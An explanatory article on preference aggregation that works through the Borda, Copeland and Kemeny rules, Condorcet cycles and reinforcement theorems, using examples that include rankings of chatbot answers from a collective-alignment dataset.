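# Combining conflicting preference rankings: Borda, Copeland and Kemeny, and what Arrow's theorem means for training AI on one objective

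## What does it mean to merge conflicting rankings into one?

Preference aggregation turns many people's rankings of the same options into one collective ranking or choice. An electorate does this when it picks a president, and a hiring committee does it when it combines its members' rankings of the applicants. Companies do it too when they train chatbots on the judgements of many people who disagree about which answers are good. The field that studies preference aggregation is social choice theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Jean-Charles de Borda and Nicolas de Condorcet pioneered the field in eighteenth-century France, and the American economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in the twentieth century.

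### Fourteen people and four answers

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank chatbot answers for a study published in August 2025 (*Collective alignment*). Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, which are the messages users send to a chatbot. For each prompt, the participant ranked four possible answers and explained the ranking in writing. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all of them had to be able to read English.

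*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset that came out of this work. The prompts are synthetic and concern topics on which people's values plausibly differ. The researchers had a language model list different points of view on the ideal reply, then had a model write replies from those points of view. Because the dataset was designed to contain a lot of disagreement, it is useful for studying what disagreement looks like but is a poor guide to how often people disagree about ordinary chatbot answers.

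One of the prompts is the question "are illegal immigrants taking jobs from citizens?" The four answers take these positions:

| Answer | Position |
|---|---|
| A | No. Immigrants fill jobs that would otherwise stay empty, and people should be free to work across borders. |
| B | No. Immigrants take part in a free labour market, and government should not interfere with it. |
| C | It depends on the job and the region. The answer gives arguments on both sides. |
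| D | No. The capitalist system is to blame for lost jobs, and it sets workers against each other. |

Fourteen people ranked these answers by their own preference. Seven put C first, and A and B got two first places each. People disagreed most about D, which three put first and four put alone in last place. One of its supporters liked it for moving the blame from immigrants to "the powers that be". Someone who ranked it last found both B and D preachy, each in favor of its own economic theory. These two people would probably still disagree if they read the answers more carefully.

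A company that wants one default chatbot still has to decide how to handle such rankings. OpenAI concedes in its account of the study that on some questions "no single default will satisfy everyone".

### Raters, profiles and margins

A *rater* is a person who ranks or compares options, and an *option* is anything raters rank, such as an election candidate or one of several AI answers to a prompt. Raters and options are called "voters" and "candidates" in voting theory and "annotators" and "completions" in machine learning, but the mathematics is the same. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) uses this correspondence to study how chatbot training combines people's judgements.

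A *ranking* orders the options from best to worst. It must be transitive, meaning that a rater who puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C. A *profile* is the full collection of the raters' rankings. The fourteen rankings of the immigration answers form one profile. Holliday and colleagues count 1,399 profiles in CoVal, each with four options and about 17 raters on average.

The basic operation on a profile is the pairwise comparison. Pick two options, ignore all the others, and count how many raters put each above the other. The option with the higher count wins the *pairwise majority*. The *margin* records by how much:

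margin(a, b) = (number of raters who put a above b) − (number of raters who put b above a)

A negative margin means that a loses to b. Raters in CoVal could declare ties, and a rater who ties two options adds nothing to either count.

On the immigration prompt, C beats A by 11 to 2, B by 10 to 3 and D by 8 to 5, with one rater undecided each time. This makes C a *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other option in head-to-head majority votes. A beats D by 7 to 6, D beats B by 7 to 6, and A beats B by 6 to 4, so the majority votes give the ranking C, A, D, B. Majority votes don't always produce a consistent ranking, and even when they do, many people may disagree with it. Here, five of the fourteen raters prefer D to C.

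### Eleven consistent raters and an inconsistent majority

It need not exist. Suppose that 11 raters rank three options as follows:

| Number of raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | A > B > C |
| 5 | B > C > A |
| 4 | C > A > B |

The pairwise comparisons come out like this:

| Comparison | Raters in favour | Raters against | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 + 4 = 6 | 5 | 1 |
| B over C | 2 + 5 = 7 | 4 | 3 |
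| C over A | 5 + 4 = 9 | 2 | 7 |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. This loop of majority preferences is called a *Condorcet cycle*. When a cycle includes every option, there is no Condorcet winner, because whichever option the group chooses, a majority prefers a specific alternative. Condorcet published this discovery in 1785, and it is known as Condorcet's paradox.

Each of the 11 raters is consistent, so the inconsistency must come from the counting. The three majorities are different sets of raters. The two raters in the top row of the profile belong to the majorities for A over B and B over C, but they oppose C over A. Each of the other two groups also belongs to two majorities and opposes the third. No consistent rater could belong to all three, because that rater's own ranking would then be circular. With two memberships each, the 11 raters provide 22 votes across the three majorities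 (6 + 7 + 9). That is an average of two thirds of the raters per comparison, which is enough for all three majorities to exceed half.

The smallest example of a cycle needs only three raters, with the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2 to 1, as shown in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), a paper on scoring AI agents, presents the same example in numerical form. Each rater's ranking becomes a table with +1 wherever the row option ranks above the column option and −1 wherever it ranks below. Each table describes a consistent ranking, but averaging the three creates a cycle, with +1/3 for A against B, for B against C and for C against A, which no ranking fits.

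The three-rater example is so symmetrical that any rule that treats all raters and all options equally must declare a three-way tie. The 11-rater profile is lopsided, with margins of 1, 3 and 7, which a rule can use to separate the options. Different rules can therefore give different results, depending on how much weight they give to the size of a majority.

An *aggregation rule* is a function that takes any profile and returns a collective result, here a ranking, possibly with ties. It must give a result for every possible profile. Three options allow six strict rankings, so 11 raters can produce 6¹¹ profiles, which is more than 362 million. The most familiar rule counts only first places. On the 11-rater profile, it ranks B first with five, C second with four and A last with two, even though six of the 11 raters prefer A to B. The Borda, Copeland and Kemeny rules use every rater's full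 ranking, in different ways. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter that covers both elections and chatbot training, calls the choice among such rules a value judgement. That is right for some uses of a rule, but for others the choice is closer to a statistical question.

### Error and conflict

Raters can disagree because some of them are mistaken (*error*) or because they want different things (*conflict*), and merging their rankings serves a different purpose in each case. When three doctors rank the same four diagnoses by probability and disagree, the purpose is to estimate what the patient has. When three friends rank four restaurants, there is no fact to estimate, and the purpose is to choose one in a way that is fair to all three. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, describe the corresponding split in political theory, between people who want collective decisions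 to be right and people who want them to be fair, and add that a defence of democracy can appeal to both.

With only two options the distinction makes little difference to the choice of rule, since there are good arguments for majority rule either way. The argument from fairness is a theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952. Suppose a rule must handle every possible combination of votes, treat all voters alike and treat both options alike. Suppose also that extra support never hurts an option, and that it breaks a tie in the option's favour. Majority rule is the only rule that meets these conditions. The argument from accuracy is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each rater is right with the same probability above one half, and the raters' errors are independent, then the majority is right more often than any single rater, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. With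 raters who are each right 60 percent of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75 percent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. (The theorem has a nasty reverse side. If the raters are each right only 40 percent of the time, the majority of 11 is right about 25 percent of the time, and adding more people makes matters worse.)

Even here the two arguments support majority rule under different conditions. Suppose one more rater joins the 11, an expert who is right 90 percent of the time. If the aim is to find the truth, unequal weights make sense, because the group would do better to follow the expert than its own majority. Using the same weights to settle a conflict would be unfair, because it would make one person a dictator.

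With three or more options, the difference also affects which rule to use. Suppose that A, B and C in the 11-rater profile have a true order of quality. No order can agree with all three majorities, so at least one majority is wrong. The 6-to-5 majority for A over B seems most likely to be wrong, because one rater's mistake could have produced it, whereas the 9-to-2 majority for C over A would take several. Basing a rule on this idea requires an assumption about how raters err, for example whether they mix up options close in quality more often than options far apart. With such an assumption, we can work out which ranking would make the profile most likely, and one rule can be better than another at finding the true order, regardless of anyone's values.

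Now suppose that the same 11 people want different things. Then none of the majorities is wrong. Six people do prefer A to B, seven do prefer B to C, nine do prefer C to A, and the cycle accurately describes the group. Any ranking will override at least one of these majorities, and the people in it are owed a reason other than that they made a mistake. Such reasons are principles about how a rule should behave, for instance that it should rank a majority favourite first when there is one, or that a rater's support for an option should never count against that option. When people want different things, it is also possible to give up on a single ranking and serve them differently. This is mostly not an option when they disagree because some of them are mistaken, since nobody would want a chatbot to resolve a dispute about a drug dosage by giving each user the answer that user prefers.

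A ballot may express what the rater would like or what the rater judges to be best, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but a profile does not show which. The same person can give different ballots for the two. CoVal has two rankings from each rater, one by personal preference and one by what would be best for the world. On the immigration prompt, eight of the fourteen raters gave two different rankings, and the number who put the even-handed answer C alone in first place rose from seven in the first ranking to nine in the second.

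Some researchers have tried to tell error from conflict by statistics alone. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences among AI-generated graphic designs, uses Condorcet cycles as the test. Purely random rankings would produce a cycle in 21.1 percent of cases. The paper reasons that opposing factions would raise the rate above this, while a weak shared order with individual noise would lower it. The rate was at or below 21.1 percent for all nine criteria examined, including typography and colour accuracy, and significantly below for four. The paper concludes that the designers share a weak common order.

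That may well be true of the designers, but in general the test cannot rule out conflict. If eight raters hold A > B > C and three hold C > B > A, the two camps disagree on every pair, but there is no cycle because the larger camp wins every comparison. Factions produce a cycle only when their rankings are rotated against each other, as in the 11-rater profile. The immigration prompt has no cycle either, but its raters' comments do not read like noise around a shared opinion.

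Raters in CoVal also reported which kind of question they thought they were answering. Across the whole dataset, they judged in 47 percent of cases that the correct answer depends on a person's values or culture, and in 29 percent that there is a single correct answer. In the rest, they were unsure or thought it depended on something else. On the immigration prompt, eight of the fourteen raters chose values or culture and four chose a single correct answer, but each of those four ranked a different answer first.

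## How do Borda, Copeland and Kemeny each produce a ranking?

The Borda, Copeland and Kemeny rules all start from the same pairwise counts n(a, b), the number of raters who put a above b. On the 11-rater profile, where A beats B by 1, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7, each rule gives a different result.

### Borda: points for position

Jean-Charles de Borda presented his rule to the French Academy of Sciences in 1770, and it appeared in 1784 in the Academy's volume for 1781. *On elections by ballot* begins with an election in which 21 voters choose among three candidates. A wins with eight votes, against seven for B and six for C, even though all 13 people who voted for B or C rank A last. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who wear each other out and then lose to a weaker third.

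His remedy was to have every voter rank all the candidates and to give points for position. With k options, the top one on a ballot gets k − 1 points, the next gets k − 2, and so on down to 0 for the last. (Borda gave the last place 1 point, but adding the same amount to every place cannot change the order.) An option's Borda score is its total over all ballots:

Borda(a) = sum over all raters of the number of options the rater puts below a

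In Borda's example, C gets 26 points, B 21 and A 16, the exact reverse of the order by first places.

Borda argued that each step down a ballot should be worth the same. His reason was that a voter who ranks A, B, C has given no reason to place B nearer to A than to C, so B belongs halfway. This argument is weak because raters with different views of B can submit the same ballot. One may find A and B almost equally good and C terrible, while another likes only A. Not knowing which of them submitted the ballot is no evidence that B is in the middle. But Borda also derived the scores without assuming anything about how far apart the options are.

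Suppose a rater puts j options below a. Then a gets j points from that ballot. It also wins j of the ballot's pairwise comparisons, one against each option below it. Adding over all raters gives another formula for the same score:

Borda(a) = sum over all other options b of n(a, b)

The Borda score is therefore the total number of votes option a would collect if the raters held a separate two-way election between a and every other option. Barnett, in *The French Connection*, notes that Borda never said why he included this version with two-way elections, and suggests he may have wanted to win over people who distrusted points, since nobody disputes how to count a vote between two candidates. Borda recommended points for practical use because the number of separate elections grows quickly (ten candidates need 45).

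On the 11-rater profile, both ways of counting give the same totals:

| Option | Points from the 2 raters with A > B > C | Points from the 5 with B > C > A | Points from the 4 with C > A > B | Pairwise votes | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 6 + 2 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 0 | 5 + 7 | 12 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 8 | 9 + 4 | 13 |

The Borda ranking is C > B > A. Adding up each option's margins gives the same order, because n(a, b) is half the number of raters plus half the margin. C's margins add up to 7 − 3 = 4, B's to 3 − 1 = 2 and A's to 1 − 7 = −6.

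### Copeland: majorities won

The Copeland rule ranks by matches won and lost instead. Copeland (1951), in *A Reasonable Social Welfare Function*, proposed it in a seminar at the University of Michigan, although the philosopher Ramon Llull had described a close relative in 1299. The formula is:

Copeland(a) = (number of options that a beats by majority) − (number of options that beat a by majority)

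Copeland's method counts a one-vote majority as much as a unanimous one. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) uses this definition. *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (Phung and Hamel, 2026) counts only the wins, which gives the same ranking as long as no pair is tied.

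Copeland gives a three-way tie on the 11-rater profile because every option has one win and one loss. The same happens with any cycle of three options, however lopsided the majorities are. More generally, if no pair is tied, a cycle anywhere in the profile leaves at least one tie in the Copeland ranking. With k options, each option has between 0 and k − 1 wins. If no two options have the same number, one has k − 1 wins and beats all the others, a second beats all but the first, and so on down to the last, so there can't be a cycle.

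### Kemeny: the fewest disagreements

In *Mathematics without Numbers*, the mathematician John Kemeny (1959) started from the distance between two rankings, measured as the number of pairs of options that they put in opposite order. This measure is now called the *Kendall tau distance*. The distance between A > B > C and B > C > A is 2, because they disagree about A and B and about A and C, but agree about B and C. The distance also equals the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that turns one ranking into the other. Here, A moves down past B and then past C.

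Kemeny derived the distance from five conditions, one of which is that renaming the options must not change it. Can and Storcken (2013), in *A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance*, showed that four of the five are enough.

The Kemeny rule picks the ranking r with the smallest total distance to the raters' rankings:

cost(r) = sum over all raters of the Kendall tau distance between r and the rater's ranking

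With three options there are only six rankings to try. B > C > A puts B above A, which six raters oppose, B above C, which four oppose, and C above A, which two oppose. Its cost is 12. The others cost more:

| Ranking | Cost | Majorities it overrules | Sum of the overruled margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| B > C > A | 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 | A over B | 1 |
| C > A > B | 5 + 7 + 2 = 14 | B over C | 3 |
| C > B > A | 6 + 7 + 2 = 15 | A over B, B over C | 4 |
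| A > B > C | 5 + 4 + 9 = 18 | C over A | 7 |
| B > A > C | 6 + 4 + 9 = 19 | A over B, C over A | 8 |
| A > C > B | 5 + 7 + 9 = 21 | B over C, C over A | 10 |

In every row, the cost is 11 plus the overruled margins. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, gives the general formula. Take a single pair of options. If a ranking follows the majority on that pair, the raters who disagree are the minority. If it overrules the majority, the raters who disagree are the majority, whose number is the minority's plus the margin. The minority's number therefore appears in the cost either way:

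cost(r) = (sum over all pairs of the smaller of n(a, b) and n(b, a)) + (sum of the margins that r overrules)

The first sum is the same for every ranking. In this profile it is 5 + 4 + 2 = 11. Only the second sum depends on r, so the Kemeny ranking is the one for which the overruled majorities have the smallest total margin.

A diagram can show the majorities as arrows, with a point for each option and, for each pair, an arrow from the winner to the loser, labelled with the margin. A ranking lists the points from left to right, and the majorities it overrules are the arrows that point left. Reversing those arrows leaves a diagram without cycles. Conversely, if reversing some set of arrows removes every cycle, the points can be listed so that all arrows point right. Finding the Kemeny ranking therefore means finding the set of arrows with the smallest total margin whose reversal removes every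 cycle. Computer scientists call this the *feedback arc set* problem, and it is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on all cases. The 11-rater profile is an easy case. It has one cycle, and the arrow to reverse is A over B, which has the smallest margin in the cycle, 1.

### Why Borda and Kemeny disagree about B and C

Borda puts C first and Kemeny puts B first, although both take the size of the majorities into account. A supporter of C can point to its 9-to-2 victory over A, but a supporter of B can reply that seven of the 11 raters prefer B to C and that a comparison with A is irrelevant.

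The Kemeny rule overrules only the weakest majority in the cycle, while the Borda ranking overrules two, A over B and B over C. A decomposition of the margins explains why Borda overrules two. H. P. Young first applied it to voting in 1974, and *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules* (2016) describes it. Any set of margins splits into a part made up of cycles and a remainder. In the remainder, the margin between two options is the difference between their total margins, divided by the number of options. For A over B, this is (−6 − 2)/3 = −8/3.

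| Comparison | Margin | Circular part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 11/3 | −8/3 |
| B over C | 3 | 11/3 | −2/3 |
| C over A | 7 | 11/3 | 10/3 |

The Borda rule in effect removes the circular part and ranks the options by the remainder. This subtracts 11/3 from each of the three majority margins. Two of the margins are smaller than that, so they change sign. This is defensible, because support that runs evenly around a circle favours no option over another. But if the raters really disagree, rather than some of them making mistakes, the cancellation is hard to justify to the people in those two majorities.

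### Five options that separate Copeland from Kemeny

With three options, a cycle makes Copeland tie, so its result never contradicts Kemeny's outright. With five options the two rules can have different winners. The table shows the margin of each row option over each column option:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Majorities won | Total margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | −9 | 3 | −6 |
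| B | −1 | – | 3 | −1 | 9 | 2 | 10 |
| C | −1 | −3 | – | 3 | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| D | −1 | 1 | −3 | – | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| E | 9 | −9 | −9 | −9 | – | 1 | −18 |

Copeland ranks A first with three wins, then B, C and D tied, then E. Kemeny gives B > C > D > E > A. This ranking overrules A's three wins and D's win over B. Each of these wins has a margin of 1, so the total overruled margin is 4.

No ranking has a smaller total overruled margin. A beats B, B beats E and E beats A, and replacing B with C or D gives two more cycles. Overruling E's win over A breaks all three but adds 9 to the total. Otherwise the ranking must overrule a different win in each cycle, which adds at least 1 each time. B, C and D form a fourth cycle that shares no pair with the other three, so it adds at least 1 more. Every ranking therefore has a total of at least 4. Any ranking with A on top must overrule E's win over A, and the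 smallest total for such a ranking is 10.

Borda also puts B first, ranking the options B > C > D > A > E. It differs from Kemeny only at the bottom, where A finishes above E even though E beats A by 9, because E loses just as heavily to B, C and D.

### Can real raters produce these margins?

McGarvey proved in 1953 that any pattern of majority wins and losses can come from a group of raters who each rank the options consistently. Debord proved in 1987 that any table of margins can too, provided that the margins are all odd or all even. This condition is necessary because each strict ranking adds either 1 or −1 to every margin, so an odd number of raters always produces odd margins and an even number always produces even ones.

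*Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* sets out the proof, which constructs the raters in pairs. Adding two raters can raise the margin of a over b by 2 without changing any other margin. One ranks a first, b second and the other options below them in some order. The other ranks those options first, in the opposite order, followed by a and then b. The two raters agree that a is above b and disagree about every other pair, so their votes on those pairs cancel. Repeating this for each pair can produce any table of even margins. If the margins are odd, the construction starts with one rater who has an arbitrary ranking. The remaining differences are then even, and pairs of raters can supply them.

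For the five-option table, the recipe needs 41 raters if the first one ranks A > B > C > D > E. A more economical profile has 19:

| Number of raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 9 | B > C > D > E > A |
| 5 | E > A > D > C > B |
| 2 | A > C > D > B > E |
| 2 | A > D > B > C > E |
| 1 | A > D > C > B > E |

Among these 19 raters, A beats B, C and D by 10 to 9 each. If the single rater in the last row changes to D > C > B > A > E, A loses all three comparisons by 9 to 10 and falls from first to last in the Copeland ranking. The Borda and Kemeny rankings do not change. Copeland is this sensitive to one rater because it ignores the size of a majority. A defender of Copeland could answer that the cutoff for a majority has to be set at some number of votes, and that a large margin shows how many people agree, not how much they care.

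### What the rules use and what they leave out

In 1977 Peter Fishburn classified voting rules by the information they use. Rules in his class C1 depend only on which option in each pair a majority prefers. *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (2016) notes that Copeland is one of them. Rules in class C2 also use the margins of those majorities, but nothing more. *Weighted tournament solutions*, by Fischer, Hudry and Niedermeier, surveys these rules. Borda and Kemeny belong to C2. Counting first places belongs to neither class, because the margins do not determine how many raters put an option first.

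So if two profiles have the same margins, each of the three rules gives the same result for both. The 19 raters above and the 41 raters from Debord's recipe get the same result under each rule, although their rankings are different. Adding 100 raters who rank A > B > C > D > E and 100 who rank the options in the opposite order would split the group into two large opposing camps without changing the result of any of the rules. One has to look at the profile itself to see how divided the raters are.

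### Ties and missing rankings

Raters often tie options. Borda usually gives each of two tied options half a point for their comparison, which is equivalent to adding up margins with the tie counted as zero. Copeland needs no adjustment. Kemeny's original definition of distance already covers rankings with ties. When a rater ties two options, that pair adds the same distance whichever way a strict ranking orders it, so it doesn't affect which strict ranking has the smallest total distance.

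On the immigration prompt, where some raters ranked answers as tied, Kemeny and Copeland both return the majority ranking, C > A > D > B. Borda ranks by total margin, which is 19 for C, −3 for D, −6 for A and −10 for B, so it gives C > D > A > B. Borda puts D, the answer that blames capitalism, second even though A beats it by 7 to 6, because D lost to C by only 3 while A lost to C by 9.

The rules can also produce ties themselves. Borda and Copeland can tie options within a ranking, while Kemeny can tie entire rankings. Suppose three raters submit A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Each of these rankings has a total of 4 pairwise disagreements with the raters' rankings, and the other three possible rankings have 5. The three submitted rankings therefore tie under Kemeny, and choosing one of them requires another method.

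Adding raters does not necessarily break a Copeland tie. With 100 copies of each of the 11 raters, the margins would be 100, 300 and 700, and A, B and C would still tie. Ties under Borda and Kemeny require sums of votes to match exactly, which is unusual in a large group. According to *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025), almost every large political election produces margins that are all different.

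Incomplete rankings are harder, because the right treatment depends on why they are incomplete. Suppose a rater names a favourite among four options and leaves the rest blank. If the rater considers the other three equally bad, they should share the points for the lower places, which gives 3 points to the favourite and 1 to each of the others. Some versions of Borda instead give 0 to unranked options. That widens the favourite's lead from 2 points to 3, so a rater can help a favourite by leaving its rivals unranked.

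If raters leave options out because they never saw them, treating the blanks as ties is wrong. Counting only the comparisons that people made avoids this, but it gives more Borda points to options that appear more often and tends to give larger margins to pairs that more people judged. Phung and Hamel define a version of the Kemeny rule that uses proportions instead of counts. It works on any table in which the two proportions for each pair add up to 1, even if the table doesn't come from complete rankings. However, it gives a 2-to-1 result from three raters the same weight as a 200-to-100 result from 300.

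## Which rules respect a majority favourite?

When a profile has a Condorcet winner, it seems natural for the collective ranking to put it first. Voting theorists call a rule *Condorcet consistent* if it always does so. Copeland and Kemeny are Condorcet consistent, but Borda is not, as five raters are enough to show:

| Number of raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A > B > C |
| 2 | B > C > A |

A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, and Copeland and Kemeny both return A > B > C. Borda gives B 7 points, A 6 and C 2, so B comes first, even though A is the Condorcet winner and the first choice of more than half the raters. One argument for B is that nobody ranks it last, while two of the five raters rank A last.

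The favourite of a much larger majority can lose in the same way. Suppose there are k options, a share p of the raters rank A first and B second, and everyone else ranks B first and A last. A then averages p(k − 1) points per rater and B averages p(k − 2) + (1 − p)(k − 1), so B finishes ahead whenever p is below (k − 1)/k. A can be the first choice of almost two thirds of the raters and still lose with three options, or of almost 90 percent with ten. No other arrangement is worse for A, so Borda is certain to put an option first only if more than (k − 1)/k of the raters rank it first.

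### Why Copeland and Kemeny never miss a Condorcet winner

Copeland always ranks a Condorcet winner first. With k options, a Condorcet winner has k − 1 wins and no losses, so it scores k − 1. Every other option has at least one loss and at most k − 2 wins, so it scores at most k − 3.

Kemeny's rule always ranks a Condorcet winner first. Suppose a ranking places the Condorcet winner lower. Swapping it with the option directly above leaves the order of every other pair unchanged. Because a majority prefers the Condorcet winner to that option, the swap reduces the total number of pairwise disagreements with the voters' rankings by the margin between the two, so the original was not a Kemeny ranking. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, use this argument and remark that Kemeny never mentioned the property, although it is an excellent reason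 to use his rule. The same argument shows more generally that in a Kemeny ranking, no option stands directly below one that it beats by majority.

When there is no Condorcet winner, the natural substitute is the *Smith set*, the smallest group of options whose members all beat every option outside the group. Every profile has one. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member, and the set contains every option when they all belong to one cycle, as they do with the 11 raters. Copeland and Kemeny both rank the whole Smith set above the remaining options.

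Suppose the Smith set has s members. Each member beats the k − s outsiders and loses to at most the other s − 1 members, so its Copeland score is at least k − 2s + 1. Each outsider loses to all s members and beats at most the other k − s − 1 outsiders, so its score is at most k − 2s − 1. Every member therefore scores at least two points more than every outsider. Under Kemeny, if a ranking put an outsider above a member, some outsider would be directly above some member. Swapping those two would reduce the ranking's total disagreement with the input rankings.

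### What Borda guarantees

Borda ranks options by total margin. The margins of a over b and b over a cancel, so the totals add up to zero. A Condorcet winner has a positive margin over every other option and therefore a positive total. Some other option must then have a negative total, so the Condorcet winner can't come last. By the same reasoning, a *Condorcet loser*, an option that loses to every other, has a negative total and can't come first. If a profile has both, the Condorcet winner finishes above the Condorcet loser.

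Borda gives a similar but weaker guarantee for the Smith set. If we add up the totals of its members, the margins between members cancel, leaving only their winning margins over outsiders. Members therefore score higher than outsiders on average, though an individual member may score lower than an outsider.

Counting first places offers neither of these guarantees. Borda's paper opens with a 21-voter election in which the option with the most first places is the Condorcet loser. Doi and Nakamura (2026) use a variant of this election to make the same point. In *Selecting a voting method*, the mathematician Donald Saari (2022) gives an example with 100 voters and five actors, one of whom is second on every ballot. That actor beats each of the others by at least 60 to 40 but has no first places, and so finishes last when only first places count. Borda's rule puts the actor first, with 300 points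 against 220 for the runner-up.

*Positional rules* give a fixed number of points for each place on the ballot. Saari reports that Borda is the only one that always ranks a Condorcet winner above a Condorcet loser.

### How often does Borda pick the Condorcet winner?

A rule's *Condorcet efficiency* is the probability that it picks the Condorcet winner, given that there is one. This probability depends on how we assume rankings are distributed. William Gehrlein and Peter Fishburn calculated it in the 1970s under *impartial culture*, the assumption that each rater independently picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. With three options and a very large number of raters, the efficiency is 90.1 percent for Borda and 75.7 percent for counting first places.

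Under impartial culture, large groups are almost evenly divided. An alternative, *impartial anonymous culture* (IAC), treats every possible division of the raters among the six rankings as equally likely, so lopsided groups are common. Wilson and Pritchard (2012), in *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis*, calculate efficiency as a ratio of volumes. The shares of raters with each of the six rankings are the coordinates of a point, and each majority contest divides the space of possible points in two. For three options and many raters, they confirm Gehrlein's earlier results: 41/45 (91.1 percent) for Borda, 119/135 (88.1 percent) for counting first places and 17/27 (63.0 percent) for a rule under which each rater votes against one option. Borda's figure is almost the same under both assumptions, but the figure for counting first places is more than 12 percentage points higher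 under IAC.

Neither assumption describes real raters. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) calls impartial culture highly unrealistic and cites an argument that it makes Condorcet winners look rarer than they are. It also reports simulations in which 15 voters prefer the options closer to them, as in many models of politics. A Condorcet winner existed in 98 percent of the simulations with three options and 59 percent of those with 50.

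Borda does less well on real data. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found a Condorcet winner in 86 percent of the elections it examined. In those elections, Borda and counting first places each picked that winner 88 percent of the time, but their worst results were far apart. Borda's lowest rate on any dataset was 77 percent, on Formula 1 results, while counting first places fell to 46 percent on rankings of cities. On datasets where the rankings were nearly identical, every rule reached at least 95 percent. Since the "elections" include races and city rankings, I would not read the 88 percent as a forecast for any particular group of people.

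### The price of following majorities

Suppose two committees vote separately on the same applicants and reach the same result. It would be odd if pooling their votes changed that result. The requirement that the result stay the same is called *reinforcement*, or consistency. When a rule returns ties, reinforcement requires the pooled vote to return exactly the results that the two committees have in common.

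Borda satisfies reinforcement because scores add up. An option with the highest score in both groups also has the highest score in the merged group. But no Condorcet-consistent rule for choosing winners can satisfy it if there are three or more options. Young and Levenglick give a short proof, which they credit to a suggestion by Bengt Hansson. The following example works in much the same way:

| Group | Number of raters | Ranking |
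|---|---|---|
| Nine raters | 3 | A > B > C |
| | 3 | B > C > A |
| | 3 | C > A > B |
| Five raters | 3 | A > C > B |
| | 2 | C > A > B |

The nine raters form a cycle, so a Condorcet-consistent rule may choose any of the three options, or several in a tie. Suppose it chooses A, alone or in a tie. A is the Condorcet winner among the five raters, so the rule must choose only A there. Reinforcement then requires A to be the only winner among all 14. But C beats both A and B by 8 to 6 in the merged group, so the rule must choose C, which is a contradiction. If the rule chooses B or C from the nine raters instead, the same argument works with the names rotated.

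This went wrong because the five raters prefer A to C by only 3 to 2, while the nine prefer C to A by 6 to 3. C could not win among the nine because B beat it there, but B no longer beats C once the five raters, who all rank B last, are added.

### How reinforcement leads to Borda

H. P. Young proved in 1974 that Borda is the only rule for choosing winners that satisfies reinforcement and three further conditions. *Neutrality* means the names of the options don't matter. *Faithfulness* means that with only one rater, the rule picks that rater's first choice. *Cancellation* means that if raters split evenly on every pair of options, all the options tie.

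Under these conditions, the rule can depend only on the margins. Suppose two groups, P and Q, have the same margins, and a third group, R, has exactly the opposite margins. Q and R together tie every pair, so by cancellation they produce a complete tie, and adding them to P leaves P's result unchanged. P and R together also tie every pair, so adding them to Q leaves Q's result unchanged. Both additions produce the same merged group, so P and Q must have the same result.

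Three raters with the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B form a cycle. The cycle treats the options symmetrically, so neutrality requires a three-way tie. By reinforcement, adding such a group to any other group never changes the result. The rule must therefore ignore the circular part of the margins. With three options, this leaves only the differences between total margins, which Borda uses. Faithfulness ensures that the rule picks the highest total rather than the lowest. Young's full proof covers any number of options.

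### How Kemeny satisfies both conditions

Young and Levenglick showed that a rule can satisfy both reinforcement and Condorcet's principle if it returns rankings rather than winners. Kemeny satisfies reinforcement for rankings because a ranking's pairwise disagreements with voters add up across groups, just as Borda scores do. If a ranking has the fewest disagreements in each of two groups, it also has the fewest in the merged group, and any ranking that ties with it there must also have the fewest in each group.

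This does not contradict the impossibility for winners, because two groups can agree on the winner while disagreeing about the rest of the ranking. For the nine raters above, Kemeny returns a tie between A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, and for the five raters it returns A > C > B. A is first in one of the three tied rankings and in the ranking of the five, but the two groups have no complete ranking in common, so reinforcement for rankings does not apply to the merged group. Kemeny can therefore return C > A > B for all 14.

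Young and Levenglick proved that Kemeny is the only ranking rule that is neutral, satisfies reinforcement and is Condorcet consistent. Their definition of Condorcet consistency requires that a rule never rank an option directly below another that it beats by majority. It also requires that if two neighbours in a winning ranking are tied by majority, the ranking with those two swapped also wins. This is a stronger condition than ranking a Condorcet winner first.

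They needed much less than this. They require only that if an option ties with every other option by majority, it can be moved anywhere in a winning ranking and the ranking still wins. With neutrality and reinforcement, this leaves just three rules: Kemeny, Kemeny upside down, and a rule that declares every ranking tied. Borda fails the condition. If one rater submits A > B > C and another B > C > A, then A ties with both B and C, while both raters prefer B to C. Under Kemeny, A can be above, between or below the other two, as long as B stays above C. Under Borda, the only winning ranking is B > A > C.

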